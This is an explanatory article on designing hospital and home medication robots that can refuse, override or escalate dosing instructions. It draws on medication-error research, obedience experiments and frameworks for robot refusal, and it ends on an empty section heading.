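# Designing care robots that can refuse or override medication instructions

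## Medication robots and the path of an order to the patient

Medication robots store, prepare, carry or hand over medicines, or remind people to take them. Hospitals use them in pharmacies and corridors, and some people have a simple version at home, the automatic pill dispenser. Almost all of them carry out whatever instruction they receive. A robot that could refuse would compare the instruction with the patient's record, earlier doses, other drugs and the safe limits for the medicine. If it found a mismatch (a dosing conflict), it would refuse.

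On a surgical ward at four in the afternoon, a nurse tells the robot to fetch two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) for a patient in pain after a hip operation. The request looks fine because a doctor has ordered paracetamol for this patient, but at half past two another nurse gave the patient two tablets of co-codamol, which combines codeine with paracetamol. Those tablets contained a gram of paracetamol. Adults should normally leave at least four hours between doses and take no more than four grams in a day. One early repeat would probably do no harm, but making the same mistake several times can damage the liver of a small or frail patient.

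The robot could wrongly refuse to bring the tablets. The patient may have vomited up the co-codamol straight after taking it, or the nurse may have entered it under the wrong name. Someone in pain would then be left waiting for a drug they should have.

Duplicates like this one are ordinary. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* examined 9,046 incident reports from South Korea between 2013 and mid-2021 and found 2,629 cases of therapeutic duplication (two medicines that do the same job), which made up 68.9% of the "wrong drug" category. Incident reports reflect what pharmacists notice and send in, so they are a poor guide to how often duplication happens on a hospital ward, but they do show that clinicians make this mistake.

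### From prescription to record

The path starts when a clinician prescribes a drug and chooses the dose, the route (for example, by mouth or into a vein) and the timing. Some doses are scheduled, such as an antibiotic every eight hours. For as-needed doses, the prescriber sets a minimum gap and a daily maximum, and a nurse or the patient decides when the pain or nausea is bad enough. The prescriber can pick the wrong drug, calculate the dose from an outdated patient weight, or order something that a colleague has already ordered under another name. In the hip patient's case, an emergency doctor might have written up the co-codamol and a ward doctor the paracetamol.

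Next, a pharmacist checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and dose limits. In the Korean reports, pharmacists or patients intercepted 88.3% of the errors before anyone took the medicine. But the pharmacist may not have the latest blood results, and at night a first dose can reach the patient before any pharmacist has seen the order. For as-needed medicines, the pharmacist approves the order only once, and someone else decides whether to give each later dose.

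Dispensing is the picking, counting and labelling of medication. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* found that most dispensing errors involved the wrong product (47.4%) or the wrong strength (34.6%) before the pharmacy brought in new technology. Errors were already rare, at 0.0063% of orders, and fell to 0.0014% as the pharmacy introduced the technology in stages.

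A nurse then gives the medicine, a step called administration. Nurses learn to check the "five rights": right patient, drug, dose, route and time. Many hospitals also use barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine packet, and software alerts the nurse if the scan does not match the order. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* summarises four systematic reviews of such scanning. They suggest that it may reduce wrong-dose, wrong-drug, wrong-patient and wrong-route errors but does little to prevent wrong-time errors, though results vary a good deal between hospitals.

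The most careful estimate of how often administration goes wrong in adults comes from *Prevalence of medication administration errors in hospitalized adults*, in which Azar, Raffoul and colleagues pooled 33 studies published up to 2017. They counted each dose as either right or wrong, and the studies fell into two clusters, with average error rates of 15% and 26%. Much of the gap seems to come from the denominator researchers used, such as all doses given or all "opportunities for error". One American study of 33,325 doses found errors in only 2%. For children, *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combined studies from 29 countries or regions and found at least one error in 32% of administrations, though single studies ranged from 3.2% in an American intensive care unit to 68% in a Malaysian neonatal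 one. Chen, Meng and colleagues also found errors in 28% of prescriptions, but they warn against comparing the two rates because a prescription and an administration are different units.

Most of these errors do little harm. The barcode paper cites an estimate that English hospitals make 37 million administration errors a year, of which about 2.8 million (7.5%) do moderate or severe harm. *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden* (Elliott, Camacho and Faria, 2020) estimates that 237.3 million errors occur in England each year across all care settings and all steps. Of those, 54.4% occur at administration, 21.3% at prescribing and 15.9% at dispensing, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *High level of medication errors in UK fortunately not clinically important*. The estimates are uncertain, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledged, because few data link particular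 errors to particular harms.

These numbers do not show what share of instructions a good robot should refuse, because Azar and colleagues define an administration error as a departure from the doctor's order as written. A nurse or robot that faithfully delivers a bad order has made no such error. The hip patient's paracetamol order, for example, is genuine, and a scan that only compares the packet with the order would raise no alarm. A robot that made only this comparison would duplicate what barcodes already do, so to stop that dose it would have to check the order itself.

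The last step is recording, and a robot that can refuse orders would depend heavily on it. If the first nurse has not yet entered the co-codamol, a robot that relies on the record would find no reason to refuse. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* compared electronic records of 11 continuously infused drugs with recordings made at the bedside. On average, a patient's administration record matched the bedside recordings 31.4% of the time. Of 199 discrepancies, 175 were missing entries and 24 were wrong doses. Intensive care staff adjust infusions constantly, so records of tablets on an ordinary ward are probably more accurate, but designers would need to know how much more accurate before letting a robot act on them.

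### Refusing, overriding and overruling

A medication instruction is any order or request from a clinician, a carer or the patient that would lead the robot to prepare, deliver or give a medicine. Refusal means that the robot does not carry out the instruction and tells the person so. Without that notice, a nurse who doesn't receive the tablets can't know whether the robot has refused or broken down.

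A robot overrides an instruction when it does something other than what it was told, such as bringing ibuprofen instead of paracetamol, halving the dose, or stopping a running infusion. People often confuse override with refusal, but the two require very different levels of trust. If the robot refuses to bring tablets, the nurse can still get them from the drawer, whereas an override gives or withdraws treatment on the machine's decision alone. Stopping an infusion may be the most dangerous thing the robot could do if the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure, even though it can seem cautious. Refusal also has dangers when the dose is urgent, but it leaves a person to decide what to do next.

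Overruling means that an authorised person makes the robot proceed after it has refused. How easily they can do this depends on the kind of stop. A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss. For example, a nurse reads "paracetamol given 90 minutes ago", confirms that she still wants the tablets, and gets them. A hard stop is a block that the user cannot pass, or can pass only through a further step such as calling a pharmacist. Escalation means that the robot passes the unresolved conflict to a named person with the authority to settle it.

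Two ratios describe how well a robot tells bad instructions from good ones:

- Sensitivity = harmful instructions refused ÷ all harmful instructions
- Specificity = correct instructions carried out ÷ all correct instructions

A missed conflict, or false negative, occurs when the robot carries out a harmful instruction, and a false refusal, or false positive, occurs when it refuses a correct one.

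An invented example shows why both sensitivity and specificity matter. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 instructions in a month, 20 of them harmful. With a sensitivity of 90%, it refuses 18 of the harmful instructions and misses two. With a specificity of 95%, it carries out 931 of the 980 correct instructions and refuses the other 49. Only 18 of its 67 refusals, about 27%, are justified, and nurses on the ward would soon learn that the robot is usually wrong when it refuses. This happens when harmful instructions are rare, even if both percentages are high. A designer who reports only sensitivity leaves out these mistaken refusals, which the staff will notice.

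### The machines, and what each could withhold

What a robot could refuse depends first on what it physically holds. Most accounts of machines in use in 2026 come from news reports and company statements, which describe tasks and hours saved but contain little information about errors.

Pharmacy robots store medicine packs and pick them to order, so they could keep a medicine from leaving the pharmacy. Hospitals have used automatic dispensing machines for years, and newer robots work alongside them. 韩 (2026), in *机器人进药房、大模型进系统！健麾信息加速布局“AI+医疗”*, describes a humanoid robot at a Shanghai hospital that recognises medicine boxes and carries them to restock the dispensing machine. It is still being trained to fill prescriptions. On the wards, automated dispensing cabinets keep drugs in locked drawers that open for a nurse who has logged in. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation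 and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a research review, includes one study in which errors fell from 5.0% to 1.0% after a hospital installed these cabinets, along with warnings that the changed routines may bring new risks.

Compounding robots mix drugs, usually for infusion into a vein, and could withhold a bag by not making it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Robots automate behind-the-scenes pharmacy work, ease pharmacists' burden*, describe one in Beijing with three arms, one each for the infusion bag, the vial and the syringe. A pharmacist loads the drawers, logs what is in them and taps the screen when a prescription arrives. The robot can't handle a new medicine until its container, dosage, compatibility and handling method are in the system. Pharmacists still handle unusual doses and judge which drugs can go together. Commercial trials began only in 2025.

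Delivery robots are the ones a visitor is most likely to meet. Many of their loads are not medicines. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes American hospitals that use them to carry specimens and move empty beds. In Moscow, six robots in two hospitals made about 4,600 deliveries in three months, roughly a quarter of them (1,170) on pharmacy routes, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026). A delivery robot could withhold a medicine by keeping its compartment shut. EirBot, a nursing robot in a Taiwanese hospital, does this in a limited sense, keeping medicines locked inside until a nurse opens the compartment with an ID card and hands them to the patient in person, according to 中央社's *機器人接手繁重任務 中亞聯大攜手史丹佛機器人中心打造更有溫度的智慧醫療* (2026). Pharmacy and delivery machines may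 become more closely linked. On 3 December 2026, the medical technology company BD (2026) announced that it was exploring pharmacy robotics with Diligent Robotics, which makes the hospital robot Moxi.

Home dispensers, which are ordinary commercial products, are much simpler. A carer or pharmacist loads a locked tray, and the device releases each compartment at a set time. It withholds the pills at all other times, but it is only following a timetable. If the timetable is wrong, it will release the wrong pills.

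Social robots talk, gesture and give reminders, but in most cases hold no medicine. The best-known is Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall with a tablet on its chest. One Pepper project comes closer than most to the idea of a robot that objects. *Avoiding medication administration errors* (Arnould, Kramer and Santschi, 2024) describes work at La Source, a nursing school in Lausanne, with the company Avatarion to make Pepper an assistant for double-checking dose calculations. In a double check, a second nurse normally repeats the calculation independently. If a patient needs 75 mg and the vial contains 50 mg in 2 ml, the answer is 3 ml, and a misplaced decimal point gives ten times too much or too little. Test users responded well and saw room for improvement. Their response is encouraging about acceptance, but it doesn't show whether Pepper catches mistakes that a tired colleague would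 miss. Testing that would require counting the wrong calculations it catches and those it lets through. Even then, a robot in this role can only object, because the nurse holds the syringe.

*Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) uses Pepper differently. Its robot is designed to guide people with dementia through taking their pills, and a language model handles the conversation. The robot leads the user to the pill bottle, points at it, gives instructions one step at a time and asks the user to confirm taking the medicine. The user opens the bottle and counts the pills, so the robot cannot hold back a second dose. So far the team has tested it in a laboratory with healthy adults and people who work in dementia care.

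The surgical-ward robot that takes a spoken request, finds the tablets and brings them to the bedside would be a mobile manipulator, a robot with wheels or legs and at least one arm. It could withhold a medicine by not picking it up or by not letting go of it. Researchers have worked on such machines for a long time. Gangaraju and colleagues mention Care-O-bot, built to pick up and place household objects for older and disabled people, and RAMCIP, a project whose robot could give reminders and deliver objects. These machines remain experimental in care. Müller, in *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*, reports on a German plan to convert Workerbot9, a robot already in series production, to support nurses. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, reviewed 22 studies of care robots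 that use large general-purpose AI models. Most of the robots mainly held conversations. The few that handled objects generally had a short list of permitted actions, and the studies mostly assessed whether people found the robots usable and acceptable.

None of the machines in everyday use decides whether a patient should have a medicine. A nurse's card opens EirBot's compartment whatever dose is inside. The Beijing robot cannot prepare a drug that nobody has entered into its system, but that limit has nothing to do with the patient. Its developer hopes that a later version will flag possible prescription problems on the pharmacist's screen, which would amount to a soft stop, but insists that the pharmacist will still decide. No robot in routine clinical use appears to have broad authority to refuse medication instructions. Designers therefore have no record of robot refusals to learn from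 and have to rely on evidence from prescribing alerts, infusion pumps, simulations and studies of human judgement.

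## Deciding which instructions a robot may refuse

A robot that carries out every instruction will carry out unsafe ones too. Professional bodies already expect nurses to object to orders that look wrong. Under Washington State Medical Association policy, for example, a nurse who suspects an error in a doctor's order is obliged to raise it with the doctor. Experiments on obedience suggest that nurses often don't object, so a robot that can refuse instructions could stop some errors that nurses leave unchallenged.

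### Why trained people carry out bad orders

The best-known of these is a field experiment that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and four colleagues published in the Journal of Nervous and Mental Disease in 1966. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each of them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg. None of the nurses had met Dr Smith, the hospital did not allow telephone orders for medicines, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. Twenty-one of the 22 went to give the pills, which were inert, before a hidden observer stopped them. The researchers also described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 of them said they would refuse. But most of that group were students at another hospital with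 no impatient doctor on the phone, so the comparison can't show how large the gap between intention and behaviour is.

About half of the 21 nurses later said that they had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A robot could deal with the oversight fairly easily, because software can compare a dose of 20 with a limit of 10 equally well at any hour. Deference is a bigger problem. The nurses told their interviewers that doctors became seriously annoyed when nurses refused telephone orders, and a robot in the room would not change that. If a nurse can overrule the robot with one tap, Dr Smith can simply tell her to do it.

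Rank and Jacobson tried to replicate the result in a 1977 study in the Journal of Health and Social Behavior, but got a very different one. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a sedative the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two prepared the dose. The other 16 tried to check the order, according to Spiegeloog's *Can the Power of Authority be Used to Improve Behaviour?* (2021).

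The scientific publisher JoVE credits the drop to the chance to discuss the order with others. That may be right, but Rank and Jacobson changed the drug, the caller and the access to colleagues together, so nobody can say which change mattered. Whichever it was, a robot could supply both knowledge and consultation by showing the nurse the dose limit and connecting her to a pharmacist. The difference between the studies is more useful for judging how much good a refusal would do. A nurse who knows the drug and has a colleague nearby will probably catch the error anyway, so the robot would be most useful to someone working alone with an unfamiliar medicine. Both experiments are small and half a century old, and electronic orders and pharmacist checks now prevent some of the failures that let Dr Smith's order through.

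Working in a team does not always stop people from following a wrong order, either. In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) put 48 paediatric resuscitation teams through a simulated emergency in which an actor playing a senior doctor ordered procainamide, a heart-rhythm drug, at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when they challenged it weakly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically, and the rate also differed between hospitals. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) tested 59 students about two weeks after a lab exercise in speaking up. An actor playing a senior doctor repeatedly failed to place a breathing tube in a mannequin, and 21 of the students did not challenge him directly, as Simply Psychology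 reports. That result is discouraging so soon after practising, although the test did not involve medication.

Responsibility seems to matter too. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses asking about the last time they had carried out or refused an order they thought inappropriate. Nurses who had complied differed from those who had refused in whom they held responsible for possible harm, but not in background or circumstances. If nurses come to expect a robot to catch mistaken orders, they may feel less responsible for the ones it lets through. None of these studies involved a robot, so this is only a guess.

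All this makes a reasonable case for a check that does not depend on rank. It doesn't show that the check should be able to block a dose, or whose instructions it should cover.

### Five conditions for accepting a command

The roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts any command. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists them as knowledge, capacity, goal priority and timing, social role and obligation, and normative permissibility. They are general conditions for robots that take spoken commands, so applying them to medicines takes some interpretation. The nurse's request for paracetamol for the hip patient can serve as a test case.

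Knowledge means that the robot knows how to do what the nurse has asked, including which product she means, where the ward keeps it and which patient is to have it. If two patients on the ward share a surname, it doesn't know enough to proceed. Capacity means that the robot is physically able to do the task, which it may not be if the drawer is empty or its gripper can't open it. Goal priority and timing matter when the robot knows how to fetch the tablets and is able to, but is halfway down the corridor with another patient's antibiotic.

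Social role concerns who is giving the instruction. A patient's nurse can ask for his paracetamol, but a man visiting the next bed can't. Briggs and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot that follows a resident to her room when its job is to stay in the common area. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz imagine a caretaker robot that leaves a sleeping old woman on a park bench because a passing prankster has ordered it to buy him a pizza. Hospital roles are more specific, since a nurse who can ask for an as-needed painkiller may not be entitled to double the dose. The robot has to check that the speaker has authority over the particular action as well as the patient.

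The instruction to fetch paracetamol fails only the last condition, permissibility, because fetching it so soon after the co-codamol would break the rule on the gap between doses.

The nurse needs to know which condition has failed, because her next step depends on it. If the drawer has jammed, she can get the tablets herself, but if the problem is the earlier dose, she should check the patient and the record first. How the robot should word its explanation is a separate question, but it matters because people sometimes give way to a protesting robot even when their instruction was harmless, as Briggs and colleagues report from experiments with towers of soda cans.

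Briggs and Scheutz programmed the conditions into a small humanoid robot and told it to walk forward at the edge of a table. It refused because it detected no support ahead. The experimenter then promised to catch it, and on the next command it walked off the edge into his hands. Similarly, a nurse might tell a robot that has refused to give a repeat dose of co-codamol that the patient vomited up the first. A good robot should be able to change its answer when it learns something new, and this is probably the most common way to correct a mistaken refusal. But Briggs and Scheutz point out that their robot could not tell a true promise from a trick, and a medication robot usually couldn't check whether the patient had vomited. It would have to accept such an explanation only from someone whose role includes assessing the patient, and record who gave it.

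The list also has a gap, because none of its five conditions makes the robot test whether refusing a command would violate a rule. The robot only tests whether carrying out the command would. This hardly matters for a robot at the edge of a table, because standing still does no harm. But a refusal harms a patient who is in pain or whose next dose of insulin is due.

### Looking past the command to the plan

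Some instructions are dangerous only because of what they lead to. Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed a model for these cases in 2021, with robot guide dogs in mind. A real guide dog will refuse to cross when a car is coming, a behaviour trainers call intelligent disobedience. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a handler who asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing he can't manage. The robot should propose another route at the turn, before they reach the crossing.

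The model has five steps. Suppose that a nurse asks for a patient's rapid-acting insulin shortly before lunch.

1. Global objectives are the standing aims that the robot keeps whoever is speaking. Here they include keeping the patient's blood sugar within a safe range.
2. Local objectives are what the nurse wants now, which is the lunchtime dose at the bedside.
3. Plan recognition means inferring how she intends to reach that goal. She will presumably inject the insulin in the next few minutes, and the meal will raise the patient's blood sugar as the insulin lowers it.
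4. In the consistency check, the robot compares this plan with both sets of objectives. The record shows that a doctor has just booked a scan and cancelled the patient's lunch. Insulin without the meal could push the blood sugar dangerously low.
5. Mediation is what the robot does about the conflict. It could tell the nurse that lunch is off and ask whether she still wants the insulin.

Checking the dose against its limit would have found nothing wrong here, so plan recognition can add real protection, but it also gives the robot a new way to be wrong. The scan may have moved to the afternoon, or the patient may have eaten a sandwich that his wife brought in. When the conflict rests on a guess about someone's plan, the robot should ask a question. It should refuse only when it can point to the conflict in the record.

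Mirsky's mediation step covers proposing an alternative, seeking clarification and, if necessary, overriding the command, which give the robot very different amounts of power. Mirsky separates them somewhat in a scale of disobedience adapted from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

An L0 machine, such as a home pill dispenser, has no autonomy and cannot disobey, although a fault may look like disobedience. An L1 machine supports a person's decision, for instance by reading out a warning. An L2 machine can disregard an instruction, as the guide dog does at the kerb. Declining to fetch paracetamol would fall at this level. An L3 machine temporarily takes control from a person. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding. The closest equivalent on a ward would be stopping an infusion that a nurse had started. An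 L4 machine breaks its own operating limits, like a warehouse robot that leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. A medication robot that unlocked a drug it had no permission to handle would do the same. An L5 machine rejects its mission altogether.

Mirsky's scale shows how far apart L2 and L4 are, but it is too loose to define what a robot is authorised to do. The definition of L1 leaves the final decision with the user, but one of the L1 examples is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. A robot that lowered a dose after a nurse had dismissed its warning would likewise be overriding her. A hospital that approved "level 1" might not realise that it had also approved this, so it is safer to list each permitted action.

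Mirsky is also cautious about high levels of disobedience in medicine. L3 works best in navigation, where the goals and rules are clear and sensors quickly show whether something has gone wrong. Surgery and mental health care lack those advantages. Medication seems to fall somewhere in between. Dose limits are written rules a robot can follow, but the harm from a wrong decision may take hours or days to appear, so the robot would rarely learn whether a refusal had been right. Mirsky recommends clear boundaries, ultimate human control over the design, and starting with settings where the robot and the people share the same aims. At a bedside, however, a patient who wants relief and a nurse who must keep to a dose limit may have different aims.

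### Declining, stopping and giving

A patient can die from a dose that a robot withheld or from one that it gave, so it isn't obvious why a designer should allow a robot to decline a dose but not to stop one or give one. Philosophers disagree about whether doing harm is morally different from allowing it, so that distinction won't settle the question. The practical differences in what information the robot needs and who can still correct a mistake are easier to defend.

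A robot needs good reason to think that an instruction conflicts with something before it declines a dose. It doesn't have to know what the patient should have instead, as long as a nurse can still get the drug from a drawer. If the robot's locked compartment contains the ward's only supply, or the robot works in the home of someone who lives alone, declining comes much closer to deciding the patient's treatment. The robot should therefore have less authority to refuse when there are fewer other ways to get the drug.

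Stopping a dose in progress takes more knowledge than refusing to start one. The clinician who started an infusion may have left the room believing it is still running. If the drug supports blood pressure, as noradrenaline does, its effect wears off within minutes, and the patient could collapse before anyone arrives. But if a patient's breathing is slowing during an opioid infusion, letting it run is dangerous. It would therefore be wrong to ban the robot from stopping any infusion, or to let it stop all of them. The robot could sound an alarm in every case and stop the infusion by itself only if a prescriber has specified the drug and the trigger in advance.

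Giving a drug that nobody ordered takes the most knowledge. The robot would have to work out what is wrong with the patient, choose a treatment and a dose, and rule out reasons against it, without relying on a clinician's judgement for any of these steps. People sometimes have this kind of authority. BCCNM, the nursing regulator in British Columbia, says nurses may give naloxone, which reverses opioids, for a suspected overdose. It also says pharmacists may adapt some prescriptions, though not those for controlled drugs or cancer chemotherapy. For example, they may dispense a 325 mg tablet when the order is for 300 mg and no 300 mg tablet exists. Under WSMA's policy, a nurse may sometimes act against a doctor's standing orders in an emergency when the doctor can't be reached in time.

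These permissions go to trained, licensed people who can examine the patient and are accountable for the result. A robot could provide most of the benefit by bringing the naloxone to the bedside and calling a nurse to give it. Where no nurse can come, as in a private home, the case for letting the robot give it is stronger, but there is also a greater risk that nobody will notice if the robot has misjudged the situation.

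### When withholding is the dangerous choice

A robot in doubt can sensibly withhold the paracetamol, because an hour's wait is unpleasant but seldom harmful, and the nurse can look into the matter in a few minutes. Withholding can't be the general rule, because it is riskier with some other drugs. This reasoning comes from ordinary pharmacology, not from any trial of robots.

When a nurse asks a care robot to give insulin to a patient who isn't eating, the robot's default should depend on the type of insulin. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which may lead to seizures and unconsciousness and can be fatal. But people with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin of their own, and without it acid can build up in the blood to a life-threatening level, sometimes within hours. If the patient's blood sugar is already low, it is reasonable for the robot to hold back the rapid-acting mealtime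 dose while someone checks. Patients with type 1 diabetes generally need the long-acting dose even when they aren't eating, because it covers the body's needs between meals.

The risk of refusing to give an anti-seizure drug depends largely on how long the refusal lasts. A tablet that arrives 20 minutes late will rarely matter, so the robot can hold a suspected duplicate while a pharmacist checks it. If nobody responds and the dose is missed, the patient may have a seizure, occasionally a prolonged one that is an emergency. An extra dose often causes no more than drowsiness or unsteadiness, although with phenytoin a small increase can raise the blood level steeply. When the robot refuses a regular anti-seizure drug, it should therefore have a deadline for resolving the refusal and a person to call. Rescue drugs, which stop a seizure already under way, are needed too urgently for even a short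 hold.

Adrenaline is the clearest example of a drug that a robot should not withhold in an emergency. In anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can close the airway, an adult needs an injection into the thigh muscle at once and often another about five minutes later. A robot that checks for duplicates would refuse the second injection, although repeating the dose is standard treatment. Adrenaline can also do harm, particularly if someone injects the dose meant for muscle into a vein. The robot can warn about the route as it hands over the syringe, but it should not wait for a reply before letting go.

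For each drug, and sometimes for each purpose it is used for, designers have to compare the harm a questionable dose might do with the harm a delay might do, and set the robot's default accordingly. Withholding the dose is a good default when a short delay is harmless, the suspected overdose is serious, and someone can quickly check whether the dose is right. If any of these conditions isn't met, the robot should have a narrower right to refuse, or none.

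### A sample division of authority

The obedience experiments also bear on who should be able to overrule a refusal. Anyone who can see the patient is well placed to correct a fact, for example by reporting that the patient vomited a dose. When the dose exceeds a limit, though, letting the person who gave the instruction confirm it would recreate the situation in Dr Smith's telephone call. Delaloye and colleagues' resuscitation teams suggest that asking a junior colleague might not help much either. A pharmacist is a better choice. In *Do you need to refuse an ED physician's order?*, Mariann Cosby, a legal nurse consultant, similarly advises human nurses to call the hospital pharmacist if the doctor insists on a doubtful dose. The pharmacist can either confirm that the dose is safe or support the nurse's concern.

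The table applies these arguments to a robot on a hospital ward where staff can also get medicines without it. It is an illustration, not a tested protocol. A hospital would have to fill in its own drugs and limits, and a home would need a different table.

| Action | Who may instruct it | What the robot may refuse | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring an as-needed painkiller | The patient's nurse | A dose too soon after the last one, or above the daily maximum | The nurse, if the record of the earlier dose is wrong; otherwise the prescriber or a pharmacist |
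| Bring mealtime insulin | The patient's nurse | A dose when blood sugar is low; if only the meal is in doubt, it asks first | The nurse, after a new blood sugar reading and a call to the prescriber |
| Bring long-acting insulin or a regular anti-seizure drug | The patient's nurse | Only a recorded duplicate or a dose above the limit, and it calls a pharmacist at once | A pharmacist or the prescriber |
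| Bring adrenaline for anaphylaxis, or a drug to stop a seizure | Any clinician present | Nothing; it hands over the drug and states any conflict aloud | Not needed |
| Stop a running infusion | The patient's nurse or the prescriber; the robot alone only on a trigger that the prescriber set in advance | Nothing, but it asks for confirmation if the drug supports blood pressure | The nurse or prescriber, who can restart the infusion after an automatic stop |
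| Change a dose or substitute a drug | The prescriber, or a pharmacist within the limits of the role | A change requested by anyone else | Nobody; the prescriber or pharmacist must enter a new order |
| Give a drug that nobody has ordered | Nobody | Every such request; it calls a clinician and may bring the emergency kit | Nobody; a clinician gives the drug in person |

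## Detecting duplicate, excessive and conflicting doses

A robot can refuse a painkiller that comes too soon after the last one only if it has data on what the tablets contain, what the patient has taken and when. Hospital software already runs many checks of this kind, usually when a doctor enters an order or a nurse records a dose. Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from studies of that software.

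Suppose a patient has taken 1 g of paracetamol at 20:00, 02:00, 08:00 and 14:00. At 16:00 she is still in pain, and a nurse tells the robot to bring her two tablets of co-codamol, which a doctor has also ordered. Before it opens a drawer, the robot should check who the patient is, which product it is about to pick up and what that product contains. It then has to check the size of the dose, the time since the last one and the total over 24 hours, and finally look for drugs of the same class, interactions and allergies.

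### Patient, product and ingredients

The robot needs an identifier from the patient, normally the barcode on the wristband, and should give the dose only if it matches the one on the order. A robot that relies on bed numbers will misidentify patients who have swapped beds. The later checks are unlikely to catch the mistake, because the robot will run them on the other patient's record.

To check the product, the robot compares the barcode on the packet with the order, but a correct barcode doesn't guarantee that the packet contains the right tablets. Pharmacy Times' *Robots Can't Beat Risky Practices* (2012) describes a patient whose pharmacy vial contained two medicines because a cell in the pharmacy's dispensing robot held a mixture of tablets instead of a single kind. A technician refilling a cell is supposed to scan the cell and then every bottle, but this one had probably scanned the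 first bottle and skipped the second, which held another drug. The patient noticed the mistake before it did any harm.

In a hospital case from the same article, a patient refused a tablet of fenofibrate (for high blood fats), and a nurse accidentally put it into an empty packet for nifedipine (for high blood pressure). The packet went back to the pharmacy and into the robot. Its barcode was intact, so the robot dispensed it to another patient as nifedipine. A nurse noticed the wrong tablet just before giving it to the patient.

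A sufficiently good camera system could provide a second check. Wilson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task*, programmed a small robot to help people sort pills into a weekly grid, but its vision system distinguished pills only by colour. Too many tablets are white for that to work on a ward. emc's *Co-codamol 30/500 Tablets*, a UK product sheet, describes one version of the drug as a white capsule-shaped tablet marked SOLPADOL or S135. A robot would have to read that marking, which it can't do through a foil blister. Preventing misfilled stock is therefore mostly up to the pharmacy, whose staff should scan every bottle and throw away any tablet that has left its packet.

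In the example, the packet contains what it should. If the robot compares only product names, it finds that the patient has had no co-codamol today and brings the tablets. To detect the problem, it has to look up the ingredients in a drug vocabulary.

RxNorm is the main American vocabulary for medicines. It gives each medicine a number that stays the same whatever name a hospital system uses, as the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* explains. "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET" both lead to number 198013. RxNorm then links that number to others for the brand, the dose form and each ingredient with its strength. A robot would start from the product code on the packet, find the RxNorm number for the tablet, follow the links to its ingredients and multiply each strength by the number of tablets. In Britain, a vocabulary called dm+d does a similar job. Two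 co-codamol tablets contain 1,000 mg of paracetamol plus 16, 30 or 60 mg of codeine, depending on the strength. The amount of paracetamol is the same in all three strengths, according to the NHS's *How and when to take co-codamol for adults*, so the robot can add it up even if the order doesn't give the strength.

The World Health Organization's ATC system classifies medicines at five levels, from the part of the body they treat down to the individual substance. The WHO Collaborating Centre that maintains it lists plain paracetamol as N02BE01 but codeine with paracetamol as N02AJ06, because it files the combination with the opioids. A robot that looked for duplicates by comparing ATC groups would miss the paracetamol in both products. Using the broad painkiller group, N02, would catch the duplicate but would also flag every patient who takes morphine and paracetamol together, which is ordinary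 treatment.

Drug vocabularies such as RxNorm have gaps. RxNorm leaves out dietary supplements and gives standard names to only about 60% of the drug names it receives, because the rest are out of scope or too ambiguous. When a lookup fails, the robot must not treat the empty result as "no conflict". The Shanghai hospital prescription checker described by Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* sensibly sends any drug without a matching code to a pharmacist.

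Their checker uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and such models are less reliable without a reference text. The model made false statements about 42 of 213 prescriptions when it didn't have the drugs' package inserts. This fell to 10 when the software looked up each drug by its code and gave the model the text of the insert. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with no reference source misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, three times, as an opioid, a calcium-channel blocker and a product containing clopidogrel.

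### Dose, interval and running total

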